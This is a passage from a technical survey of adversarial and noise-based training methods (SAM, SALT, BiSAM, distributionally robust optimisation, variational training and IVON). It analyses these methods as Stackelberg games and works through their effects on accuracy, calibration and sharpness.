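where h(δ) shrinks to zero as δ does. The left inequality makes ε* the best reply in its neighbourhood. The right one means that the learner can't gain from a small move once the adversary has adjusted its reply. The adjustment may be larger than the learner's own move, as long as it also becomes small.

For example, let f = 2wε − ½w² − ½ε², with no limit on ε. If ε stays at 0, the learner can lower the loss by moving away from w = 0, so (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary's best reply to w is ε = 2w, which makes the loss 1.5w². A learner who anticipates this reply chooses w = 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

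A global solution may fail the local test. In the coin-toss example, w = 0 is the minimax choice and ε = ρ is a best reply to it. If the learner moves slightly to the left, every reply near +ρ gives a lower loss than before, and the adversary must switch to −ρ to raise it. An algorithm that follows only one of these two replies will therefore register a lower loss even though the worst-case loss has risen.

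### The leader's gradient

The learner wants to minimise F(θ) = f(θ, ε(θ)), where ε(θ) is the reply to θ. By the chain rule,

dF/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dε/dθ)ᵀ ∂f/∂ε.

The last term describes how a change in θ alters the reply. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which the learner can ignore it. Suppose f and its gradient in θ are continuous, the set of allowed perturbations is closed, bounded and independent of θ, and there is a single best reply ε*. Then the gradient of the worst-case loss is ∂f/∂θ at ε*. If ε* lies inside the set, the last term vanishes because ∂f/∂ε is zero there. If ε* lies on the edge of a fixed ball, ∂f/∂ε points straight outwards and the reply can only move along the edge, so the product of ∂f/∂ε and the change in the reply is still zero.

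The earlier example confirms this. With the exact reply ε = 2w, the loss is 1.5w², which has slope 3w. Treating ε as fixed gives a slope of 2ε − w, which is also 3w when ε = 2w.

When the adversary's reply is only approximate, omitting the gradient term through the adversary can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the adversary starts at ε = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.2, reaching ε = 0.4w. The loss after this reply is 0.22w², with slope 0.44w, so gradient descent would move w towards zero. Treating ε as fixed instead gives a slope of 0.8w − w = −0.2w, so descent moves w away from zero.

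SAM's reply is also approximate. With ĝ for g/‖g‖ and g′ for the gradient at the shifted point, the term that SAM drops is

(ρ/‖g‖) H (g′ − ĝĝᵀg′).

The bracket contains the component of g′ perpendicular to g, which is zero when the two gradients are parallel. They would be parallel if SAM's step reached an exact best reply on the boundary of the ball.

The dropped term can be large. For the earlier loss ½(100w₁² + w₂²) at (0.001, 1) with ρ = 0.1, SAM uses the gradient (1.1, 1.1), and adding the dropped term gives about (10.8, 1.1). The exact worst-case loss has the gradient (10.1, 1.0), so in this case the full derivative of the one-step approximation is much closer to the exact gradient than SAM's gradient is.

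Yet Foret and colleagues got worse test error when they kept the term. One possible reason is that it makes training less stable. In the two-weight example, the one-step objective has a curvature in w₁ of about 11,000 near zero, compared with 100 for the original loss, so it would need a learning rate roughly a hundred times smaller. Such a small example is limited evidence, but it shows how a more accurate gradient could make training worse.

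The exact worst-case loss may not be differentiable where two best replies tie. In the coin-toss example, it is ½λ(|w| + ρ)², which has a kink at w = 0. There, the reply +ρ gives the slope λρ and the reply −ρ gives −λρ. By Danskin's theorem, the rate of change in any direction is the largest one that any of the best replies gives. The loss therefore increases in both directions from w = 0, although neither slope is zero. Averaging the two slopes with equal weights gives zero, and those weights are the probabilities of the fair coin.

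Danskin's theorem also fails when the ball depends on the weights, as in ASAM. If the loss is ½λw² and the adversary may shift w by up to ρ|w|, the worst-case loss is ½λ(1 + ρ)²w², with slope λ(1 + ρ)²w. Finding the exact worst shift and holding it fixed while differentiating gives λ(1 + ρ)w, which is too small by a factor of 1 + ρ. The value of the game also changes, because the learner can choose w = 0, which shrinks the ball to a point and reduces the worst-case loss to zero.

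In a large network the missing factor is probably harmless. For ASAM's perturbation, ε_i = |θ_i|u_i with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, the exact gradient multiplies the i-th entry of g′ by 1 + u_i or 1 − u_i, depending on the sign of θ_i. Xie, Latorre and colleagues (2024) trained ASAM with ρ = 2 in *Improving SAM Requires Rethinking its Optimization Formulation*. If a perturbation of that size is spread over 10 million weights, a typical u_i is about 0.0006. The factor would matter only if the perturbation were concentrated on a few weights.

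### SALT: differentiating through the adversary

Some methods keep the term that SAM drops. *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents one for language tasks, called SALT. SALT's adversary perturbs inputs rather than weights. Since words are discrete, it changes their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network.

The learner minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for each example,

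α × KL(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x + δ, θ)),

where f(x, θ) is the network's vector of predicted probabilities and α sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities move when δ changes the input. The adversary starts from a small random δ and takes K steps of gradient ascent on this divergence, returning to a ball of fixed radius whenever it leaves it.

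SALT also differentiates through the K steps that update δ, whereas conventional training would treat δ as fixed. This technique, known as unrolling, uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of δ after each step from the derivative after the previous step. It requires Hessian-vector products but not the full Hessian, and Zuo and colleagues say that two extra backward passes are enough to approximate each product.

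They compared SALT mainly with SMART, which uses the same kind of penalty but doesn't differentiate through the adversary. The translation scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. They also fine-tuned BERT-base, a pretrained language model from 2018, on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Task | No adversary | SMART | SALT |
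|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German (4.5 million training sentences) | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE, average on development data | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

On the first three tasks, which have only 133,000 to 224,000 training sentences, SALT improved on SMART by at least as much as SMART improved on training without an adversary. SALT also did better on Adversarial NLI, a set of test questions that people wrote to fool language models. Its accuracy on the development data was 49.3%, compared with 47.8% for SMART and 46.8% for plain BERT-base.

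Zuo and colleagues attribute these gains to SALT giving the learner the lead, whereas a conventional zero-sum game puts the two players on an equal footing and can let the adversary become too strong. This seems only half right, because the conventional objective is a minimum over θ of a maximum over δ, which already puts the learner first. If the adversary's reply were exact and unique, SALT's extra term would vanish by Danskin's theorem and the two methods would compute the same gradient. They differ because the adversary takes only one step in the translation experiments and two on GLUE. SALT is better described as training against a weak adversary with a gradient that correctly accounts for the adversary's exact procedure.

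The extra term may have helped here and hurt in SAM partly because the perturbations differ in dimension. Zuo and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to unroll the training of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Later studies found that unrolling did not reliably help. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, because the unrolled steps ran over all the weights of a network, while SALT's run only over the embeddings of one example. SAM also perturbs all the weights, so the term it drops may be noisy for the same reason. The experiments described here do not show this directly, and the comparison with SMART does not isolate the effect of the extra term, since SMART also includes a separate change to the optimiser.

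There is also a little evidence on SALT's calibration. On SST, a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, Zuo and colleagues report that BERT-base and SMART were more often overconfident than SALT and had a higher ECE. They presumably used the development set, since GLUE's test labels are private. That set has 872 sentences, and BERT-base gets only about 60 of them wrong, which is very little data for an ECE with ten bins. The comparison also involves no distribution shift.

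*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same Stackelberg form for groups of cooperating agents, such as controllers of neighbouring traffic lights, for the sake of stability. If a small change in the attack can cause a large change in the learner's best response, as in the endless cycle of the coin-toss game, a learner that anticipates the attack should adjust less abruptly.

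### BiSAM: players with different losses

SALT changes the gradient but not the adversary's objective. Xie and colleagues argue that SAM gives the adversary the wrong objective. A classifier's users care about its error rate, which is the average of the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). This loss jumps between two values, so training needs a smooth substitute. Cross-entropy works for the learner because it is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss (after rescaling, if one uses natural logarithms), so pushing it down also pushes down the error rate. But an adversary can raise cross-entropy without causing any errors.

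Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the adversary can reach two outcomes for an example. In the first, the right class has a probability just above 0.001 and all the others are at or just below 0.001, so the answer is right but the cross-entropy is 6.9. In the second, the right class has probability 0.49 and a wrong one has 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy picks the first outcome, even though the second would cause an error.

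Their method, BiSAM, therefore gives the adversary a lower bound on the 0–1 loss. For each class j, it takes the logit of j minus the logit of the right class, which is positive if j would beat the right answer. It passes this margin x through a function such as

φ(x) = 1 − log(1 + e^(γ − x)), with γ = log(e − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0, approaches 1 for large margins and falls steadily for negative ones. A smooth version of the maximum then combines the classes. The rest works as in SAM, except that the adversary's step follows the gradient of this quantity while the learner still uses cross-entropy.

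The game is no longer zero-sum, and this weakens the case for ignoring the reply's dependence on θ. Zucchet and Sacramento give the general formula. If the follower minimises a loss L_in over its choice φ and the leader minimises L_out, the leader's gradient is

∂L_out/∂θ − (∂L_out/∂φ)(∂²L_in/∂φ²)⁻¹(∂²L_in/∂θ∂φ),

provided that the Hessian in the middle is invertible. In a zero-sum game L_in is −L_out, so ∂L_out/∂φ is zero at the follower's best reply and the correction disappears. When the losses differ, it generally remains even if the reply is exact. A ball adds a constraint to this formula, but the conclusion is the same. BiSAM leaves the correction out, as SAM does. Strictly speaking, it takes an approximate step in a Stackelberg game without using the leader's advantage.

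Its adversary does cause more errors. On a 56-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, BiSAM's perturbations turned more right answers into wrong ones than SAM's did. The effect on test accuracy was much smaller. Xie and colleagues averaged five architectures on each CIFAR dataset, with six runs per architecture, and gave ordinary training twice as many epochs:

| Test data | Ordinary training | SAM | BiSAM |
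|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48% | 95.78% | 95.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.93% | 78.52% | 78.78% |

BiSAM increases SAM's gain by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by 44% on CIFAR-100. The differences consistently favor BiSAM, but most of those for individual architectures are within the spread between runs. On ImageNet, with three runs each, BiSAM reached 75.96% ± 0.15 accuracy and SAM reached 75.83% ± 0.16. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, BiSAM reached 50.0% and SAM 44.7%, but SAM's runs varied by four points, and SAM was slightly ahead at 40% corruption.

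Making the adversary better at its task, like adding ascent steps, brings small gains at most. Xie and colleagues did not measure calibration, and the direction of any effect is hard to guess. An adversary that targets errors acts mostly on examples near the decision boundary, where confidence is already low, and much less on the highly confident answers that cause overconfidence.

### When the adversary chooses the data

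In another family of games, the adversary changes the data distribution and leaves the weights alone. The learner minimises the highest average loss over a set U of distributions near the training data:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where z is an example and its label. This addresses distribution shift directly, provided that the real shift lies in U. The adversary's choice is itself a probability distribution, so randomising over data points is part of the game from the start.

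Stackelberg equilibria exist here under mild conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for their own choice of U in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assuming that the weights come from a closed and bounded set and that the loss satisfies some continuity and growth conditions. The worst case is then attained for every θ, and some θ minimises it. Boundedness is a real restriction, because a loss such as log(1 + e^(−w)) keeps falling as w grows and has no minimum unless something limits w.

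For a Nash equilibrium they also assume that the loss is convex in θ. The game then has the same value whichever player moves first, as in the coin-toss game, but the assumption excludes deep networks. Gao and colleagues point out that, for attacks on inputs, earlier proofs that a Nash equilibrium exists assume the learner can choose from a convex set, such as all probability distributions over classifiers. In practice, people train one network of a fixed depth and width. Gao and colleagues prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists for such networks. With a particular margin loss, the equilibrium network also has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with that structure. These theorems don't guarantee that training will find the best possible network.

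Liu and colleagues' set U combines two kinds of change to the data. The adversary first moves the examples, within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance they travel. It then reweights them, within a limit γ on a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Moving the examples represents attacks on inputs, and reweighting them represents the error from a finite sample. In practice, the algorithm attacks each image in a batch and then puts more weight on the images with the highest losses.

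The aim is to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then declines. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet and attacks that change each pixel value by up to 8/255, they found:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under attack, best epoch | Under attack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| Wasserstein set only | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
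| Combined set | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

The combined set more than halves the decline, but its best epoch is worse than that of either alternative. Someone who selects the best checkpoint using held-out attacked images would do better without the reweighting.

The paper's guarantee is also much weaker than it looks. With high probability, the combined worst-case training loss is an upper bound on the loss under the true distribution, but only if γn exceeds m log(4/δ), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of balls of small radius δ needed to cover the data space. With γ = 0.1 and 50,000 images, m can be at most about 3,600. Liu and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 effective dimensions, which reduces m. But even two balls per dimension would make 2^26, or about 67 million, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

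The same kind of game has been used to train language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer a person preferred relative to the other. In *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the model the leader and let the follower choose the worst preference distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the observed one. They prove that the leader's regret, its shortfall from the best policy for the true preferences, is at most 2Cr for any true distribution within that distance, where C bounds how fast performance changes with the distribution.

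They contrast this with DPO, whose regret they say grows linearly with the size of the shift. The comparison is uneven because the advantage they calculate applies to shifts larger than 2r, which lie outside the ball where their own guarantee holds. Inside the ball, DPO would have the same guarantee if C applies to every policy. DPO picks the best policy for the observed preferences, and a shift of size r can lower that policy's performance by at most Cr and raise any other policy's by at most Cr, so DPO's regret is also at most 2Cr. The theorems therefore give little reason to prefer the game to DPO.

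Their algorithm starts with 2,000 human preferences, a thirtieth of the full dataset, has the model rank its own answers to new prompts, and reweights these pairs adversarially. After at most three rounds, a GPT-4 judge on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark preferred the answers of Mistral-7B in 35.8% of comparisons and those of Llama3-8B-Instruct in 40.1%. Correcting for answer length lowers these figures to 24.4% and 33.3%. These win rates measure the whole procedure, including the self-labelling, and not its robustness to a shift in preferences.

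*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) casts doubt on games in which the adversary can only reweight the data. It studies adversaries that may change the weight of each example within a limit on an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes Kullback–Leibler, and shows that the game often produces the same classifier as ordinary training.

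The reason is easiest to see with the 0–1 loss. Every wrong answer has a loss of 1, so the adversary moves probability weight from the right answers to the wrong ones, as far as the limit allows. For a given limit, the worst-case error depends only on the original error rate. With a Kullback–Leibler limit of 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes about 26%, and one of 20% becomes about 40%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, so minimising one minimises the other, at least until the adversary can push the error to 100%.

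Hu and colleagues give two further results for cross-entropy and similar losses, which are the ones used in training. First, if the learner can represent any function and knows the true training distribution, the game has a solution that predicts the same classes as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error. The second result covers limited data and a limited model with a single output, as in two-class problems. In that case, any stationary point of the game is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. Some of those examples may just have wrong labels, so the steeper loss can do more harm than good. Hu and colleagues therefore propose restricting the adversary with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

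By the same reasoning, the reweighting in Liu and colleagues' method can't change which network has the lowest worst-case error rate. Its effect on robust overfitting presumably comes from how it alters cross-entropy training on a finite sample.

This argument does not apply to weight perturbation. Two networks with the same error rate can differ greatly in how many errors a small shift of their weights causes, so the worst-case error is not a function of the ordinary error alone. Hu and colleagues' theorems also concern only the predicted class. A steeper loss could still change the network's confidence, for better or worse, even where it leaves every prediction the same.

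## Weight noise and variational training

Training with weight noise uses random perturbations instead of SAM's worst-case ones, so it lowers the expected loss rather than the worst-case loss. Researchers call several practices of this kind "Bayesian", but only one of them changes the confidence of a network that has already been trained.

### What can change a network's confidence

The simplest method fixes the noise distribution in advance, for example as a Gaussian with the same small variance for every weight. Each training step draws noise ε, computes the gradient at θ + ε and uses it to update the weights θ. After training, the network predicts with θ, without added noise. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Cong and colleagues, 2025) treats this method as a special case of variational training in which only the centre of the distribution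 is learned.

Full variational training also learns how much noise each weight can tolerate, giving every weight a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. At test time, posterior averaging draws several sets of weights from these distributions, runs the input through each set and averages the predicted probabilities.

Averaging predictions over samples of the weights directly changes the network's confidence. Suppose a network has two classes, and with the mean weights the logit of the correct class is 3 higher than the other, which gives a confidence of 0.95. If two samples of the weights give differences of 0 and 6, their confidences are 0.50 and 0.998, and the average is 0.75. An averaged prediction is never more confident than its samples are on average, because the highest average probability can't exceed the average of the highest probabilities. Confidence tends to fall most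 on inputs where the samples disagree, whereas temperature scaling divides the logits by the same number for every input.

Noise during training affects confidence only through the mean weights it leads to, and it may shift them toward overconfident predictions. In the same example, suppose the noise always shifts the logit difference up or down by 3. Raising the difference from 3 to 6 then lowers the expected loss by 0.32, but the noise-free loss by only 0.05. Noise therefore strengthens the incentive to raise the logits of examples that the network already gets right. A network that then predicts with the mean weights, without noise, could be more overconfident than one trained ordinarily. A real network is more complicated, because the effect of the noise on the logits also changes during training.

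### The variational objective

Let N be the number of training examples and L the average NLL, so that the weights θ give the training labels a probability of exp(−N L(θ)). A prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before anyone looks at the data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = exp(−N L(θ)) p(θ) / p(D).

The denominator p(D), known as the evidence, is an integral over all possible weights, and nobody can compute it for a large network. Variational training instead picks a distribution q from a simple family and brings it as close to the posterior as possible, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing out that divergence gives

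KL(q ‖ posterior) = N E_q[L(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p) + log p(D).

The last term does not depend on q, so it is enough to minimise

J(q) = N E_q[L(θ)] + KL(q ‖ p).

A divergence is never negative, so −J is at most log p(D). This explains its usual name, the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

The usual family is a Gaussian with independent noise for each weight. If the prior is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the penalty is

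KL(q ‖ p) = Σ [(μ_i² + σ_i²)/(2s²) − log(σ_i/s) − ½].

The term in μ_i² is ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. The logarithm keeps the noise from vanishing, since the penalty becomes infinite as σ_i approaches zero.

For a single weight with curvature h, noise adds ½hσ² to the expected loss. Setting the derivative of J with respect to σ to zero gives

σ² = 1/(Nh + 1/s²).

Steeper directions therefore get less noise. With 50,000 examples, s = 1 and h = 1, the best σ is about 0.0045. If h = 0, the data do not constrain the weight, and σ stays at the prior's value of 1.

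Training needs gradients with respect to μ and σ. The standard device is to write a random weight as θ = μ + σz, where z is a standard normal number. After dividing J by N, one step is:

1. Draw z_i for every weight and set θ_i = μ_i + σ_i z_i.
2. Compute the gradient g of a batch's loss at θ.
3. Replace μ_i with μ_i − η(g_i + μ_i/(Ns²)).
4. Replace σ_i with σ_i − η(g_i z_i + σ_i/(Ns²) − 1/(Nσ_i)).

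The product g_i z_i appears because raising σ_i by a small amount moves θ_i by z_i times that amount. If the loss tends to rise in the direction of the noise, the product is positive on average and σ_i shrinks. Each step takes one forward and backward pass, compared with two for SAM, but the method stores two numbers per weight.

This is essentially Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues published in 2015. Graves had adapted variational training to ordinary neural networks in 2011. Random error in the gradients was a persistent problem, because when all the examples in a batch share one draw of z, its error affects them all and does not average out. Flipout, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each example its own version of the perturbation by flipping signs at random. In SAM, the number of examples that share a perturbation changes the objective. In variational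 training, Flipout reduces the variance of the gradient without changing the expected loss, because a mean does not depend on whether the draws are shared.

These methods did not scale well to larger networks. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained a small network, a 20-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10. Even there, Bayes by Backprop was less accurate than ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), at 91.09% against 91.86%, and worse calibrated, with an ECE of 5.3% against 4.0%.

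### IVON

Shen and colleagues' own method, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), instead computes σ from a running estimate h of each weight's curvature. The formula above then becomes σ = 1/√(N(h + δ)), where δ = 1/(Ns²). The mean μ moves by −η(g + δμ)/(h + δ), where g is the gradient smoothed over recent steps, so weights with higher curvature get shorter steps as well as less noise.

The curvature estimate costs almost nothing, because it reuses the gradient at the sampled weights:

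ĥ = g(θ − μ)/σ².

For the loss ½hw² with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, a draw of z = 1 gives ĥ = 11h, and a draw of z = −1 gives −9h. These average to the correct value, h, but each is far off, so IVON averages over a long window, often around 100,000 steps. A negative value of h + δ would leave σ undefined, and an extra term in the running average prevents this. If x is the change that plain averaging would make to h + δ, as a fraction of its current value, IVON multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + ½x². This factor is never below ½, so a positive h + δ stays positive.

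Shen and colleagues reported results both for the mean weights and for an average over 64 samples. The comparison separates the effect of noisy training from that of posterior averaging. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Network and data | SGD | IVON, mean weights | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.63%, 3.8% | 77.30%, 3.5% | 77.46%, 2.2% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 61.39%, 13.8% | 62.41%, 15.0% | 62.68%, 1.9% |
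| PreResNet-110, TinyImageNet | 59.39%, 17.6% | 60.85%, 5.3% | 61.25%, 4.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.46%, 11.3% | 74.51%, 15.2% | 75.14%, 2.1% |
| PreResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 74.19%, 13.7% | 75.23%, 13.6% | 75.81%, 3.0% |

In four of the five cases, most of the accuracy gain comes from training and is already present with the mean weights. Noisy training without averaging clearly improved calibration in only one case, PreResNet-110 on TinyImageNet, where the mean weights are much better calibrated than the SGD weights. For both ResNet-18 networks, the mean weights are worse calibrated than the SGD weights, as the two-class example suggested they could be, and averaging removes most of the calibration error.

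Too much averaging can also worsen calibration. On CIFAR-10, IVON with a 20-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.8%. Combining five separately trained IVON networks raised accuracy from 92.71% to 94.37% and improved the NLL, but ECE rose to 2.9%, probably because the extra averaging made the predictions underconfident. Dropout, which switches off random units, also reached 0.8% when Shen and colleagues left it on at test time and averaged the outputs. They did not include temperature scaling in the comparison.

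IVON needs a suitable starting value for h, which sets the initial noise. With h = 0.001, which gives noise of about 0.14 per weight, the 20-layer ResNet stayed at 9.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes, no better than guessing. With h = 0.1, which gives noise of about 0.014, it reached 92.25%. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, but could not explain why.

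### Language models and costs

The method also trains language models from scratch, which no earlier variational method had done at this scale. Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2, a text-predicting network from 2019, on 49.2 billion tokens (word fragments). All three are tiny by current standards. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, on held-out text. Compared with AdamW, the usual optimiser for such models, IVON lowered perplexity from 18.1 to 17.9 with 125 million weights and from 13.0 to 12.6 with 773 million. They tuned IVON's settings on a smaller model but took AdamW's from earlier work, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

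The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. DeBERTaV3, a pretrained model with 440 million weights, averaged 90.7 on eight GLUE tasks with AdamW and 91.1 with IVON. But DeBERTaV3's developers had reported AdamW results that average 91.4, which Shen and colleagues could not reproduce. RoBERTa, a smaller model, averaged 85.9 with AdamW and 86.0 with IVON. All these IVON scores use the mean weights, so they don't test posterior averaging. Ghosh and colleagues cite later work in which variational fine-tuning of Llama-2, with 7 billion weights, improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration by 4.6%. That work trained only small matrices added to the model.

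A more distinctive use of IVON is merging several fine-tuned models into one. A common method weights each model's changes by an estimate of their curvature, which normally requires another pass over the training data, but IVON already produces one during training. When Shen and colleagues merged five RoBERTa models for judging reviews, average accuracy was 94.0% with IVON's estimate and 93.9% with the estimate from the extra pass.

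The IVON paper describes the method's computational requirements as nearly identical to those of standard optimisers. This holds for the 20-layer ResNet, which took 0.38 hours with either. For GPT-2, training time rose by about a fifth, from 15.0 to 18.5 hours with 125 million weights and from 37.5 to 44.7 hours with 355 million, and peak memory rose by 6% and 17% respectively. The paper suggests that the sampling step and unoptimised code may be responsible. Prediction with the mean weights needs no extra computation, but averaging over 64 weight samples takes 64 forward passes. With GPT-2, averaging improved perplexity only with more than about eight samples. For a deployed language model, the extra passes could easily take more computation than IVON adds to training.

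### The trouble with priors

Nobody knows what distribution the weights of a ResNet should have, so people choose a convenient prior, such as the Gaussian above. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so the prior's penalty, which is summed over weights, can outweigh the data term, which is summed over examples.

Suppose the loss for some weight w is ½h(w − a)², which is lowest at w = a. The best mean under J is then a × Nh/(Nh + 1/s²). With 50,000 examples and s = 1, a weight with curvature h = 0.00001 gets a mean of only a/3 and noise of 0.82. One such weight hardly matters, but a network that relies on thousands of them together may fail to fit even its training data. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker et al., 2022) covers an extreme version of this problem, where "mean-field" refers to independent noise for each weight.

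The usual remedy is to multiply the prior penalty by a small number τ. With τ = 0.01, the weight in the example keeps 98% of its preferred value and its noise drops to 0.14. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (Marusic, Wenger and colleagues, 2026) describes heavy down-weighting as common practice. It works, but it undermines the Bayesian justification. Dividing the whole objective by τ restores the full penalty but multiplies the data term by 1/τ, as if the dataset contained a hundred copies of every example. The noise then understates the uncertainty implied by the stated prior and the real data. IVON mostly uses the true dataset size N, but Shen and colleagues found larger values helpful when fine-tuning on very small datasets.

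### Training without a prior penalty

Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*, drop the penalty and minimise the expected loss alone. They argue that the noise need not shrink to zero, even without the penalty's logarithm to prevent it, because zero noise is only one of many solutions when a network has more weights than examples.

Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (1, 0) and target 1. The squared loss is (w₁ − 1)². If each weight wᵢ has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the expected loss is (μ₁ − 1)² + σ₁². When both means start at 0 and both standard deviations at 1, gradient descent moves μ₁ to 1 and σ₁ to 0. The loss doesn't involve w₂, so μ₂ stays at 0 and σ₂ at 1. After training, the model's prediction has a standard deviation of 0 for the input (1, 0) and 1 for the input (0, 1).

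Wenger and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. Gradient descent reaches the Gaussian closest to its starting distribution among all those with the lowest possible expected loss. Closeness here means 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on squared movements. In the example, the squared distance is 1 for the change in μ₁ plus 1 for the change in σ₁, and any change to w₂'s distribution would add to it. A Kullback–Leibler penalty could not select this solution, because the penalty is infinite when σ₁ = 0. For linear models, drawing many models from the starting distribution and training each separately would produce the same final distribution. Wenger and colleagues prove a similar result for two-class problems, after rescaling the mean, which otherwise grows without limit.

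Without the penalty, the starting distribution acts as the prior. In the example, σ₂ keeps its initial value however much data of the form (1, 0) is used for training. The network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice. The method does avoid the underfitting, because there is no longer a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution to fit the data.

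The theorem does not cover deep networks, but a small experiment by Marusic and colleagues gave a result consistent with it. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three data points, with noise only in the output layer. The variance of its predictions at those points fell by several orders of magnitude, while the total variance of the weights stayed close to its starting value.

Wenger and colleagues limited the extra computation and memory by drawing a single weight sample per step and putting noise only in the input and output layers. Memory use rose by as little as about 10%, and training time was similar to that of an ordinary network. The single sample makes the gradients noisier, so they often needed a lower learning rate and sometimes slightly more epochs. On ordinary images, with LeNet5 and a 34-layer ResNet, accuracy was about the same as for other Bayesian methods and lower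 than for an ensemble of separately trained networks. The method was consistently among the three best calibrated, along with ensembles and temperature scaling, so on familiar data it has no clear calibration advantage over temperature scaling, which only fits one number after training.

### The edge of stability

Shen and colleagues suspect that IVON's gains come partly from finding flatter minima. Möllenhoff and Khan showed in 2023 that SAM optimises a relaxed form of the expected loss. One theory of why noise leads to flatter minima starts from the learning rate.

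On the loss ½hw², a step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches zero only if h is below 2/η, which is 20 when η = 0.1. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. In deep networks, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. This regime is called the edge of stability. Training on a purely quadratic loss would diverge at that point, but in a network the curvature changes as the weights move. Ghosh and colleagues explain, following earlier work, that the oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions.

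Weight noise lowers the limit. Let g = hw be the gradient at the mean weight, and average the gradient over M noisy copies, each with variance σ². Every copy adds h times its noise to the gradient, so the average has a variance of h²σ²/M. The expected change in the loss at the mean weight after one step is

−ηg² + ½η²h(g² + h²σ²/M).

The noise makes only the second, harmful term larger. With γ = g²/(h²σ²), the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient from a single sample, the change is negative when

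h < (2/η) × 1/(1 + 1/(Mγ)).

For η = 0.1 and γ = 1, the limit is 10 with one sample, 16 with four and 18.8 with sixteen, compared with 20 without noise. Using fewer samples therefore pushes training out of regions where ordinary gradient descent could stay.

Marusic and colleagues prove that the same condition guarantees progress on average for any loss with bounded curvature, where γ is the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the total variance of a one-sample gradient. In their linear model with learned noise, γ stays at 1 throughout exact training if it starts there and the data come from the prior. Ghosh and colleagues analyse fixed noise and solve the inequality for h, because γ depends on h. For g = 1 and σ = 0.1, the limit on h is 10 with one sample and only 17.0 with sixteen, because γ is lower at the higher curvature.

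Both results describe a single step. That a network's sharpness should settle near the limit is a hypothesis, and it needs measurements.

Ghosh and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, using squared loss and the full training set at every step. With fixed Gaussian noise, all three networks had lower sharpness and higher test accuracy than with noise-free gradient descent. In the fully connected network, sharpness closely followed the predicted limit as the gradient changed. More noise and fewer samples lowered sharpness further at each of three learning rates, until some runs diverged. The sharpness results are good evidence for the mechanism, but the accuracy gain is less informative because hardly anyone trains on the full dataset at every step, and ordinary small batches also introduce noise that can lead to flatter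 minima.

They also compared IVON with Adam, measuring curvature after rescaling each weight by the optimiser's step size for that weight. IVON's curvature was consistently below 2/η, the value typical of Adam, and larger posterior noise lowered it further. But they have no exact limit for IVON, because its noise and step sizes change together.

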